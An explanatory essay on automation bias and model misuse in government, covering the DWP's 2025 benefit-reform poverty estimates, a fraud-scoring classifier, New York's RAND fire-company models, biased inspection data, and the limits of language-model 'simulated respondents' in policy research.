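# Automation bias in government and policy simulation: why officials over-trust model outputs and how to counter it

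## Policy models, automated advice and the two ways of misusing them

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when a system gives no warning, more than the system's accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits, where pilots acted on false alarms or missed faults that the instruments had failed to report. Officials now face a similar problem when they use computer models to decide which benefit claims to investigate, or to estimate what a tax change will raise or how many people a reform will make poor. They can also make the opposite mistake and reject automated advice that is more accurate than their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

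In March 2025, British ministers had an estimate of how their planned benefit changes would affect poverty. They planned to tighten the rules for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps with the extra costs of disability, to cut the health-related part of Universal Credit for new claimants, and to raise Universal Credit's standard rate. In *Spring Statement 2025 health and disability benefit reforms* (2025), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimated that these changes would put another 250,000 people, including 50,000 children, in relative poverty after housing costs in 2029/30. Relative poverty means living on less than 60% of the median household income, adjusted for household size.

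The number came from the department's Policy Simulation Model. DWP's July update, *Spring statement social security changes* (2025), sets out the method. The analysts begin with households that answered the Family Resources Survey, a national survey of incomes. They use forecasts of benefit caseloads to project this sample to 2029/30, work out each household's income under the existing rules, and count the people below the poverty line. Then they change the rules, keep everything else the same and count again. The minister sees the difference between the two counts, rounded to the nearest 50,000.

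The model makes the strong assumption that everything else stays the same, so nobody in it takes a job because a benefit has shrunk. The estimate also left out any effect of £1 billion a year in new employment support, and DWP warned readers not to treat the figure as the overall effect of the reforms.

Euronews (2025) reported that the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, called the assessment too limited because it ignored people returning to work, and said she was "absolutely certain" the reforms would get people into jobs. She was right about the omission, but she needed an employment estimate to justify her certainty, and the official forecast did not supply one. OBR's *The potential impacts of welfare reforms that have not been incorporated* (2025) explains that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent fiscal forecaster, had included only one of the welfare measures in its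 employment forecast, and that measure lowered employment by 16,000. Resolution Foundation's *No workaround* (2025) points out that more than half of the support money would come only in 2029-30, the year of the poverty estimate. The omission was a good reason to doubt that poverty would rise by exactly 250,000, but not to be sure that it wouldn't rise at all.

Ministers then retreated twice. They first limited the new PIP rule to new claims and protected existing Universal Credit health claimants against inflation, which cut the estimated increase to 150,000, according to the version of DWP's *Spring statement social security changes* before July's. They then took the PIP clause out of the Bill, and the July estimate became 50,000 *fewer* people in poverty. The estimate moved by 300,000 in a few months mainly because the policy changed. The method barely did, so the swing does not show that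 the model is worthless. It does not show that the first estimate was right, either. Ministers dropped the original package before it took effect, and even if they had kept it, the estimate was the difference between poverty with the package and poverty without it, only one of which could have happened.

### One claim or a whole population

The same department also uses a very different kind of model. New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance on their first payment, and DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a machine-learning classifier that scores these requests for fraud risk before any money is paid. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the department trained the classifier on past claims and fraud referrals, and a caseworker reviews each claim it flags. A fairness assessment of DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*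 reports that new claimants received 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024 to 2025.

A fraud score is case-level advice, meaning a model's output about one person, claim or target. The poverty estimate came from a policy simulation, a model that analysts run to estimate how a proposed policy would affect a population, an economy or some other system. Deference looks different in the two settings. A caseworker gets a flag, accepts or rejects it, and moves on to the next claim. Sometimes a document turns up later that shows whether the decision was right. A minister gets one number, usually through several layers of analysts and advisers, and weighs it against cost, law and votes. Unlike a caseworker, she can also change the question by changing the policy, as ministers did here.

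Most experiments on automation bias use advice about individual cases, because an experimenter can show people a hundred cases with known answers. It is unclear how far their results apply to a Chancellor with a single poverty estimate.

### What goes into a policy simulation and what comes out

DWP's poverty model is a microsimulation. It applies a set of tax or benefit rules to household records to calculate gains, losses and poverty counts, first for each household and then in total. The model is static, which means it assumes people do not change their behaviour when the rules change. Other microsimulations add assumptions about how many people would work more or less.

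A macroeconomic model represents the economy as a system of equations. One equation might relate household spending to income and interest rates, and another might relate wages to unemployment. The economist feeds in recent data, the proposed change in tax or spending, and assumptions about whatever the equations leave out, such as the oil price. The model then projects growth, inflation, employment and government borrowing over several years.

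The simplest epidemic models divide a population of *N* people into the susceptible (*S*), the infected (*I*) and the recovered. Each day, β × *S* × *I* / *N* people catch the disease and γ × *I* recover, so early in an outbreak each case leads to about β/γ others. If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1, that ratio is three. A policy that halved contacts would halve β and lower the ratio to 1.5, so the epidemic would still grow, but more slowly. The modeller enters these rates, the number of people infected at the start and the assumed effect of the policy. The model then produces a curve of infections, from which she can estimate hospital admissions and deaths.

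In an agent-based model, the modeller writes rules for how thousands of people or firms behave, such as when a household moves, whom a worker meets and how a shop sets its prices. Rents, traffic or infections emerge from their interactions. Because the rules usually involve chance, she runs the model many times and gets a spread of results.

Simulated respondents are the newest of these tools. A researcher describes a person to a language model (for example, a 45-year-old nurse who rents her home) and asks it to answer a question about a policy as that person would. Thousands of these answers together resemble a survey.

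All of these models can fail in two separate ways, and officials need to know which failure their analysts have checked for. The Government Analysis Function, the network of analysts across UK departments, distinguishes verification from validation in its quality manual, *The AQuA Book* (2025). Verification is checking that a model does what its specification requires. Validation is checking that it is fit for its intended use, where possible against real outcomes. Suppose DWP's analysts have verified that their model applies every benefit rule correctly. It may then be valid for estimating how the new rules would alter incomes if nobody changed their behaviour, but the same error-free run is not valid for the question Reeves was answering, whether the whole reform would make more people poor.

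Both checks are harder with a black-box model, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot readily understand. An analyst can follow one household through a microsimulation line by line but cannot trace a language model's output in the same way. The Government Analysis Function treats most AI models as black boxes, along with proprietary models whose owners keep the workings secret.

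### Following advice and rejecting it

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. A caseworker makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice, such as refusing an advance because the classifier flagged an honest request, even though the claimant's documents are in order. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system didn't alert her, such as paying an unflagged request with an obviously false address.

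Omissions are easy to overlook in policy simulation, where they take the form of a missing row in a table. For example, DWP estimated that 96% of the families who stood to lose money from the 2025 benefit reforms had a disabled person in the household. But its analysts could not estimate the effect on poverty among people in these families. DWP explained that this was because the model defines disability differently from the official poverty statistics. An official who assumed that the missing figure meant there was no effect would have made an error of omission about the people the reforms affected most.

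Selective adherence is following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes, including stereotypes. A caseworker does this if she upholds flags against claimants from one group but dismisses the same flags against another. A minister can do it too. The publication with the poverty estimate also gave a figure of £4.8 billion for savings from the reforms, and a minister might quote the savings with confidence while dismissing the poverty count as mere modelling. That alone would not prove selective adherence, since the two figures came from different methods and one may deserve more trust. But she would need to give that reason, and to give it again when the figures pointed the other way.

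The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the evidence allows. An override is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation, and it can be good or bad.

| | The official follows the advice | The official overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: the error that algorithm aversion produces |
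| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error that automation bias produces | Appropriate reliance |

A single case of misusing a model's output does not establish a bias, because anyone can be fooled by a plausible score. The bias is a pattern over many decisions, and measuring how often officials agree with the model does not reveal it.

Suppose three officials review the same 100 cases, with advice on each case that is right in 90 and wrong in 10. Each case needs a yes or no decision, so overriding the advice gives the correct decision when the advice is wrong and a mistake when it is right.

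| | Right advice followed (of 90) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 90 | 10 | 100% | 90 |
| Official B | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100 |
| Official C | 80 | 10 | 90% | 80 |

Officials B and C each accept 90 of the model's 100 recommendations, but B rejects all 10 wrong ones, while C accepts those and rejects 10 right ones. The agency would do better to remove C and let the model decide. A accepts every recommendation, so her review changes nothing. Because only a tenth of the recommendations are wrong, an official's handling of them can shift her agreement rate by at most ten points, and a few rejections of right advice can hide even that. The share of the 10 wrong recommendations that an official follows measures over-reliance, and the share of the 90 right ones that she rejects measures the opposite error.

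Following all 10 wrong recommendations does not by itself show that A is biased. If she could not have told from the file which recommendations were wrong, and would get only 80 cases right by herself, then following every recommendation is her best policy. A fairer test is to have comparable officials decide the same cases without the model. If they get 4 of those 10 wrong, and officials who see the advice get 9 wrong, the advice has caused about 5 extra errors.

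Real agencies seldom have figures like these. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter in which DWP said that agents had rejected around 7,000 high-risk advance requests after review over three years. This shows that flags have consequences, but finding errors of commission would require knowing how many of the 7,000 claimants were honest. Any errors of omission would be among the far larger number of requests that the department paid.

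The calculation is usually impossible for a policy simulation, because there aren't 100 comparable reforms with known results. An outsider can instead check whether the official used the number for a purpose the analysts had validated it for and, if she departed from it, whether she had evidence for doing so.

### How much governments use these systems

The US federal government publishes a yearly inventory of its AI systems. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) last updated the 2025 edition in April 2026. That edition lists 3,611 use cases, and agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

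The federal AI inventory counts use cases, not decisions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI for its work, so one entry may be a tool that thousands of employees use every day or a laboratory prototype. Agencies may report common office uses collectively, including drafting briefings and summarising long reports, which are two of the ways a model's output reaches senior officials. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also includes systems that nobody is using yet. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that, where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60% of entries were pilots or had not reached deployment. The total does not separate case-level advice from policy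 simulation, and a conventional microsimulation like DWP's, which applies written rules and does not learn from data, would probably not count as AI.

Growth figures deserve even less weight. Government Executive reports a 105% rise from 2024 and Brookings a 69% rise, because they use different totals for 2024. Part of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said the agency had changed its reporting and that its use of AI had not changed much.

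The high-impact label can miss automation bias because it applies when an AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision, and agencies have used that wording to take systems off the list. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process at all. Official A's cases support her objection, because the model's output is officially only advice to her but in practice determines all 100 of her decisions.

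Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires. Even a complete entry would not show how often staff override the system or follow it when it is wrong, because OMB has no field for either. OMB does ask agencies whether they train staff to interpret the system's output, whether they monitor it for harm and whether people can appeal.

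## How biased data and wrong assumptions enter a policy simulation

An official who relies on a policy simulation also relies on choices other people made when they collected the data and built the model. They chose which people and events to record, which measurable quantity would represent the outcome she cares about, what to assume about how people would behave under the new policy, what to leave out, and how far to apply the model beyond the conditions they had data for. A bad choice at any of these points can produce an ordinary-looking number even if the program has no errors. Most of the evidence here concerns policy simulations, but biased records also harm advice on individual cases, and the same records can be used for both.

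### Whom the agency has checked

Suppose a benefits agency covers two districts, A and B, with 10,000 claimants each, and overpays 5% of the claimants in each. Past inspectors checked 40% of the claims in A and 10% in B, perhaps because A was closer to their office. They caught every overpayment among the claims they checked.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
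| True overpayments | 500 | 500 |
| Claims checked | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Overpayments on record | 200 | 50 |
| Recorded overpayments per claimant | 2% | 0.5% |
| Overpayments found per check | 5% | 5% |

Officials might check claimants in district A four times as often as those in district B, even though one check in 20 finds an overpayment in either district. An analyst then trains a model on recorded overpayments per claimant, which treats every unchecked claimant as correctly paid. The model therefore rates claimants in A as four times as risky as those in B, and a caseworker who uses it will see more flags on people in A. A second analyst uses the same rates in a simulation to estimate what extra inspections would recover. The simulation wrongly predicts four times as many overpayments per check in A as in B.

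Dividing by the number of checks instead of the number of claimants corrects the error, giving both districts an overpayment rate of 5% (200 out of 4,000 and 50 out of 1,000). This works only because the agency counted its checks and the inspectors' choice of claims within each district was unrelated to risk. If the inspectors in district B had followed tip-offs and found 100 overpayments in their 1,000 checks, the same calculation would give B a rate of 10%, twice the true rate. To find the true rate, an agency has to check some claims at random.

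The agency's routine checks would not expose the error and could easily make it worse. Suppose it can make 5,000 checks next year and puts all of them in A, where the simulation predicts a 2% yield, or 100 overpayments. The inspectors find 250, because the true rate is still 5%, and the model seems to work even better than predicted. They find none in B because they made no checks there. The records now show 450 overpayments in A and 50 in B, so a retrained model rates A nine times as risky as B. A more cautious agency might split its checks four to one between A and B, in line with the predicted risk. It would again find 200 overpayments in A and 50 in B, so the original error would persist.

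Biased data can create a feedback loop, and policing is the usual example. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) imagines a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average amount of crime. The police pay it extra attention and so record more crime there than elsewhere. If they then use a model trained on those records to decide where to patrol, they will send more officers to the same streets.

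Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that more data cannot fix this problem in simulations of marginalised groups, because the historical records an analyst would test the model against are a product of discriminatory policy. They also describe a loop in which a department publishes a provisional estimate, later analysts treat it as an established baseline, and those analysts calibrate the next model to match it. Their paper contains no measurements, and it mainly concerns simulations in which language models play the people, which have their own stereotyping problems.

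In the example of the two districts, 1,000 random checks in each would remove most of the bias, which suggests that Luo and colleagues claim too much. Their argument is stronger when past policy has changed people's behavior as well as the records. If years of inspections have frightened eligible families in district A out of claiming, analysts who rely on even a perfect survey of the remaining claimants would mistake an effect of the inspections for a fact about the district.

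### A number that stands in for the outcome

Analysts often cannot measure what a policy is meant to achieve, so they choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that they expect to move with it. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer who wants software to pick out good employees and defines them as those who are rarely late. If poorer people live further from work and depend on unreliable buses, the software will rate them lower however well they do the job.

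He also describes a real case from the 1980s, when a British medical school wrote a program to sort its applicants and used earlier admissions decisions as a proxy for merit. The earlier selectors had discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, and the program reproduced their bias.

Both examples concern advice on individual cases, where someone can identify the people who lose out and compare a rejected applicant's file with an accepted one's. A policy simulation reports totals and averages, so a bad proxy can hurt a whole neighbourhood without any individual file looking wrong.

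### People who change their behaviour

The data in a policy simulation were collected under earlier policies. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that this undermines forecasts of a new policy's effects, because people adjust to the policy and the patterns in the old data stop holding. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

Suppose a benefit pays £1,000 a year to anyone who earns less than £10,000, and the government considers raising the limit to £12,000. Records show 20,000 people earning between those two amounts, so a static model estimates the extra cost at £20 million a year. But someone on £12,300 can now turn down overtime, lose just over £300 in pay and gain £1,000. If 5,000 people do this, the reform costs £25 million a year. The old records don't show this behaviour, because under the old limit a person on £12,300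 had no reason to work less.

The two districts would not stay equal either. Once claimants in B learn that nobody checks there, some may stop reporting changes in their income. The true overpayment rate in B would then rise, but the agency would record no new overpayments there.

Rachel Reeves made a version of the Lucas critique when she objected that DWP's poverty estimate ignored people returning to work. But Lucas's argument doesn't establish how large the response will be or in which direction, so an analyst has to look for evidence of both. In the benefit example, the analyst could count people earning just above the old limit. If surprisingly few earn £10,300, some people have probably been cutting their hours to qualify, and the analyst could use the size of the gap to estimate how many would do the same at £12,000. Lucas's remedy was to model the preferences and constraints behind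 people's choices, which he expected to stay the same when policy changed, but this also relies on assumptions, and they are harder to check than wage records.

### Gaps that matter only when conditions change

Every model leaves things out, and an omission that does no harm in normal conditions can ruin a forecast about unusual ones. New York's police department learned this in the late 1970s, when it used a model of patrol cars from the New York City–RAND Institute, a partnership between the city and the RAND Corporation. The model estimated how long callers would wait for a car and treated every call as needing only one, but more than 30% of calls in New York drew more than one.

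*Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) explains that the model did not allow for several cars per call, so analysts compensated by raising the number of calls. This adjustment can work fairly well when a force has plenty of cars. But after the city cut its force, the department found that the model significantly underestimated the delays. The adjustment had failed under the cutbacks that the city had used the model to plan. The department could compare the predicted waits with actual ones, and it commissioned a new version from Linda Green that allowed for several cars per call.

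### New York's fire companies

The institute's work for the fire department is better known and far more disputed. Alarms in the city rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while firefighting resources hardly grew. In 1968 the institute began to study how many fire companies (crews with their own engine or ladder truck) the city needed and where to put them.

Researchers at the New York City-Rand Institute, including Peter Kolesar, relied heavily on the square root law, which holds that the average distance from a fire to the nearest available fire company is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies in the area. Suppose the average trip in a region is 2 miles with one company. With four companies it is 1 mile (2 divided by the square root of 4), and with 25 it is 0.4 miles. Closing one of the four adds about 800 feet to the average trip, while closing one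 of the 25 adds about 40 feet. A planner who wants to protect response times will therefore close companies where there are many.

Nobody in the department knew how fast fire engines went, so the researchers timed them to test the travel part of the model, although some of the stopwatches were thrown against firehouse walls. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) reports that the researchers validated the travel model in New York and that recent changes to the city's fire companies "were based partially on this analysis".

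But the city wanted to save lives and property, and response time was only a proxy for that. Thomson (2012), writing in the magazine *Fire Engineering*, quotes a 1975 article in which the modellers presumed that faster responses would mean fewer deaths and less damage, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". She argues that the proxy was misleading. The city had historically put extra companies where there were many fires, so the places with the fastest responses also had the heaviest losses, and a rule designed to protect average response times takes companies away from those places. Her maps use fires from 2002 to 2010, so they support her point about the proxy but cannot show what happened in the 1970s. The modellers partly guarded against this problem by comparing regions with similar levels of hazard.

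In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others. It also began sending fewer companies initially to alarms that seemed less serious in the busiest areas. According to the team's *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the changes saved more than $5 million a year, reduced the companies' workload and distributed the companies more equitably. More closures followed, and the two sides count them differently. Green and Kolesar report that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies. Wallace (1988), in *A Synergism of Plagues*, counts about 50 units that the city disbanded or moved away from high-fire areas between 1972 and 1976.

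Rodrick Wallace, an epidemiologist, and Deborah Wallace became the models' main critics. While the city was making these cuts, the time engine companies spent fighting building fires rose 43%, from 44,000 to 63,000 hours. Wallace explains the rise as a kind of contagion. When a building burns badly, nearby landlords become more likely to abandon theirs, displaced families crowd into other housing, and the overcrowded housing catches fire more often. In this account, a good fire service limits the spread of fires as immunisation limits disease, and closing companies sets off an epidemic of fires.

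RAND's travel model could not represent any of this because the alarm rate was one of its inputs. In the model, a closure could lengthen an engine's journey but not cause another fire.

How much harm the closures did is still in dispute. Wallace's evidence covers more than one change in service. Fire damage levelled off after the city opened about 20 companies between 1968 and 1972, then rose again once the cuts began. It fell after 1976 without any improvement in the service, which he attributes to the most vulnerable housing having already burned. That may be right, but an explanation that fits both a rise and a fall is hard to test with citywide totals. The city also cut the number of firefighters in each company, and total staffing dropped from 14,700 in 1970 to 10,200 in 1976. Even if the cuts as a whole made the fires worse, the closures the models recommended were only part of those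 cuts.

Other researchers blame the landlords. The Bronx lost more than 100,000 homes between 1970 and 1981, a fifth of its housing, according to the introduction to *Fighting Fire*, an excerpt from Ansfield's book. The New Republic's review of the book, *Who Burned the Bronx?*, describes how government-backed insurance schemes, known as FAIR plans, let landlords insure buildings for far more than they were worth. One landlord bought a house for $5,000 and insured it for $250,000. *Arson-for-Profit* (1978), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also listed overinsurance among the factors that people cited as causes of arson for profit. *The Bronx Is Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) studied how the plans contributed to urban disinvestment.

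Buildings burned in poor neighbourhoods across the country in that decade, so New York's closures cannot be the whole explanation. They may still have made New York's fires worse, because even when a landlord starts a fire for the insurance, a stretched fire service can let it spread to the next building. The publisher's description of Flood's *The Fires* goes further than the evidence supports when it blames the displacement of more than 600,000 people on the withdrawal of fire protection, "all based on RAND's computer model".

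The modellers and their critics also make different comparisons. The Wallaces attacked the models in 1980 in *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models*. *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* replied that the Wallaces were repeating allegations they had made for more than three years. Green and Kolesar later defended the models more fully. In their account, the city was in a severe budget crisis by 1974 and the mayor's office explicitly asked for closures. The models helped to find the least harmful ones, though other considerations, some overtly political, also affected the choice.

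Wallace answers the budget argument by saying that most of the closures came well before the fiscal crisis of 1975. But he compares the closures with no closures, while the defenders compare them with the closures the city would have picked without a model. Both sides could be right, since the cuts may have been disastrous and a commissioner working from instinct might still have chosen worse ones.

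### Varying the inputs

Sensitivity analysis is the standard way to find out how much a model's result depends on its uncertain inputs. The analyst changes an input within a plausible range, reruns the model and records how much the result changes. She can change one input at a time or vary all the uncertain inputs together over many runs. The second method, called global sensitivity analysis, can reveal inputs that matter only in combination.

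Suppose a city plans to close nine of the 25 fire companies in a region where the average trip is 0.4 miles. By the square root law, the average trip rises to 0.5 miles. If fire engines average 20 miles an hour, the closures add 18 seconds to that trip. The analyst is unsure of the speed, so she also tries 15 miles an hour, which gives 24 seconds, and 25 miles an hour, which gives 14. The official learns that uncertainty about speed changes the answer by only a few seconds.

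But no equation in this model connects the number of fires to the number of companies. The analyst could vary the speed ten thousand times and never see a closure lead to a fire. She could also raise the number of alarms by 20%, but unless she already suspected the link, she would raise it equally in the runs with and without closures. If the Wallaces are right, the reassuringly narrow range of results leaves out the largest effect.

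Varying the inputs also fails to expose bias in the records. If the analyst in the two-district example varies each recorded rate by 10% in either direction, district A looks between 3.3 and 4.9 times as risky as district B. The two districts are actually equally risky, and none of her runs comes close to showing that.

Finding a missing mechanism requires looking outside the model. The New York police did this when they compared predicted delays with real ones. Analysts can also build a second model on different principles and compare the results. Or they can ask the people who live with the policy, who may notice failures that technical reviewers miss, as Luo and colleagues point out.

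Ansfield recounts how, after a fire killed a four-year-old boy in 1976, tenants in Boston's Fenway neighbourhood traced who owned the burned buildings, what they were worth and how much insurance they carried. The tenants then developed algorithms that used this information, including how often a building had changed hands, to predict which buildings would burn next. Sensitivity analysis on a travel-time model would not have uncovered the insurance policies. The tenants' investigation helped break up an arson ring whose 33 alleged members included landlords, insurance brokers, police officers and the city's chief fire marshal, who had blamed the fires on vandals and drunks. By 1979 federal agencies were paying the group to train others in its methods.

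### The case for modest models, and the reply

In June 2020, as governments used epidemic models to decide on lockdowns, the statistician Andrea Saltelli and 21 co-authors published a manifesto in *Nature*, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*. They asked modellers to run global sensitivity analyses that vary a model's equations and boundaries as well as its inputs. They also warned against adding detail for its own sake. Each new detail adds quantities to estimate, and the errors in those estimates can build up until a large model is less certain than a small one.

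The rest of the manifesto is about how people use the results. Saltelli and his co-authors argue that modellers' interests and training shape the question a model addresses, that a precise number can obscure other explanations, and that experts should admit when a question has no numerical answer. The first point applies well to New York, which asked where it could close fire companies with the least effect on response times. Asking which neighbourhoods were most likely to burn would have required a different model.

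The manifesto calls for frank disclosure, not an end to modelling, and Joshua Epstein's *Why Model?* (2008) gives a good reason to keep modelling. Epstein, who helped to develop agent-based models, argued that anyone who imagines how a policy will turn out is already using a model, but one in their head, where nobody else can inspect its assumptions or check whether they are consistent.

New York's fire department before 1968 supports Epstein's argument. According to Green and Kolesar, it had five years of computerised alarm records that nobody had analysed. A commissioner who closed fire companies on instinct would also have been guessing how response times affect deaths, probably without writing the guess down. Because the RAND team recorded its guess, Thomson could quote it 37 years later.

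But publishing an assumption doesn't guarantee that anyone will challenge it successfully. The firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods sued to stop the closures and lost. Green and Kolesar report that they lost partly because the city's analysis was strong.

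## Simulated populations built from language models

The RAND travel model left out landlords. To include them, the researchers would have needed a rule for what a landlord does when the nearest fire company closes, and nobody had one. A language model seems to make such a rule unnecessary, because a researcher can describe a landlord and the closure, ask what the landlord would do next, and get a fluent answer every time. Finding out whether real landlords would do the same is harder, and many researchers don't try. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 such studies, 15 of which checked only whether the simulated behaviour looked plausible.

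Most tests of these policy simulations measure how closely simulated people resemble real ones, not how readily officials defer to the results.

### Building a simulated population

In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), who work at the consultancy PwC, describe a small simulation meant to predict how people in the United Arab Emirates would change their movements as the government tightened or relaxed its COVID-19 restrictions.

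They began by writing ten personas, one for an Emirati and nine for expatriates, with different jobs and attitudes to risk. Other researchers base their personas on real people. The dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025) contains answers from 2,058 Americans, who spent an average of 2.4 hours each on 500 questions about their finances, personality, reasoning and background. A researcher can create a simulated respondent, called a digital twin, by putting one person's answers into a prompt and asking the language model to respond as that person would.

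For each date, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small Google model, received a prompt containing the persona, the date and the strictness of the policy restrictions on a scale from 0 to 100. The model had to estimate six probabilities, such as the chance that this person would go to work. Each persona answered alone, but in some other simulations the agents send each other messages, so advice or rumours can spread.

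The researchers then averaged the ten answers. An average probability of 0.4 cannot be compared directly with the real data, which came from Google and recorded how far visits to workplaces and other places had risen or fallen since before the pandemic. So they calibrated the simulation with a simple formula for each type of place:

predicted change in visits = α × average probability + β

They chose α and β to fit the data from April 2020 to March 2021. If α were 100 and β were −80, a probability of 0.4 would become a 40% fall in visits. They then tested the calibrated simulation on dates from October 2021 onwards.

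As a baseline, Koaik and colleagues used gradient boosting, a standard machine-learning method, to predict visits from past restrictions and the calendar. Across the six types of place, the simulation's average error was 25.8 percentage points and the baseline's was 32.5, so the simulation's error was 21% lower. But the simulation did worse on three of the six, and its whole advantage came from workplaces, where its error was 8 points and the baseline's was 70. Across the other five, the simulation's average error was 29.4 points and the baseline's was 24.9. The test covered only ten dates. The researchers also name a simpler baseline, which assumes that tomorrow will be like today, but they give no result for it.

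Without calibration, the average error was 78 points. Part of that error reflects the different units, but the calibrated version still depends on a year of data about how people responded to earlier restrictions. A government that wants to simulate a policy it has never tried has no such data. The Lucas critique also applies, because α and β may change when the policy does.

### What "95% accurate" can mean

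Companies that sell simulated respondents often summarize their accuracy as a single percentage. A common method is to subtract the mean absolute error, the average gap between the simulated and real percentages, from 100.

A simulation's accuracy score means little until someone works out what a simple guess would have scored on the same questions. Suppose a buyer tests a simulation on many yes-or-no questions, and the true "yes" shares are spread evenly between 40% and 60%. Guessing 50% every time would be wrong by 5 points on average, which makes the guess "95% accurate". If the true shares were spread evenly between 5% and 95% instead, the same guess would be off by 22.5 points on average and would score 77.5%, so a simulation that scored 95% on those questions would be impressive.

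A good score on current opinions doesn't show that a simulation can predict how a policy would change them. For example, a simulation might correctly estimate that 48% of a city's voters support a congestion charge, but fail to predict that a discount for low-paid workers would raise support to 51%.

| | Support without the discount | Support with the discount | "Accuracy" | Predicted effect of the discount |
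|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real voters | 48% | 51% | | +3 points |
| A guess of 50% every time | 50% | 50% | 98.5% | None |
| A simulation that is always 5 points too high | 53% | 56% | 95% | +3 points |

The guess scores higher than the simulation, but it is useless to a mayor deciding whether to offer the discount, because only the simulation gets the discount's effect right. To find out whether a product can predict the effect of a change, a buyer needs to test it on changes, for example against an experiment in which half of a group of real people read about the charge with the discount and half read about it without.

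Real surveys are also poor at detecting small changes, because two polls of 1,000 people can differ by 4 points through chance alone. A simulation can have a million respondents, which almost eliminates this chance error. But if the language model misrepresents how low-paid drivers think, the error affects all the simulated low-paid drivers, and adding more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

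### Tests against real people

In *Out of one, many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues described real survey participants to GPT-3 and found that its answers could reproduce the pattern of the participants' political opinions. Sleegers, in *synthetic respondents*, credits them with the term "silicon sampling". In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's simulated respondents varied too little and that their answers depended on how the researchers worded the prompt.

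Suppose 60 of 100 nurses support a reform, and a researcher writes 100 similar nurse personas and asks a model for one answer from each. If the model gives the most likely answer every time, all 100 answers are yes and the variation disappears. The simulation correctly identifies the majority view but overstates its support by 40 percentage points. If the researcher instead asks for the probability that each persona supports the reform, and the model gives 60% each time, the estimated total is correct.

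Researchers at Prolific, an online survey platform, used a language model to try to reproduce the answers of 996 Americans to questions about politics and consumer products. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, they first asked the model to estimate the overall percentages without telling it anything about the participants. Then they simulated the 996 people one by one from their demographic details, which roughly tripled the error. Adding interview transcripts helped, but the first estimate was still more accurate. Asking each simulated person for probabilities cut the error by 35% to 48%. No method was as accurate as a second sample of real people. The method that was worst at reproducing the spread of opinion was also among the best at picking the most popular answer, so a vendor could make a poor method look good by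 reporting only how often it picked that answer.

A persona can also distort the group it is meant to represent. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested four models, including GPT-4. They argue that people seldom state their identity when they write online, so a model asked to speak as, say, a blind woman may draw on what other people write about blind women. It may also give every member of the group similar opinions. An official who used such a simulation to learn how a reform would affect disabled people might get answers that repeat her own department's stereotypes but read as if disabled people had written them.

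Errors for particular groups can be large. Verasight, another survey company, compared several language models with its own polling on Donald Trump's approval and on which party people would vote for. According to results quoted by FlowingData, the models missed the overall figures by 4 to 23 percentage points and the figures for demographic subgroups by about 8 points on average. The error for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump was 15 points. The models almost never answered "don't know", though about 3% of people did.

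Those models are no longer the newest, and better ones may make smaller errors. But Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) ran four experiments for Verasight that copied popular industry methods, and concluded in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that digital twins could not replace real respondents in any way they had tried. A better model might also predict a president's popularity accurately without simulating anybody, because its training data included hundreds of published polls about it. It would have no such polls to draw on if a minister asked about an unannounced reform.

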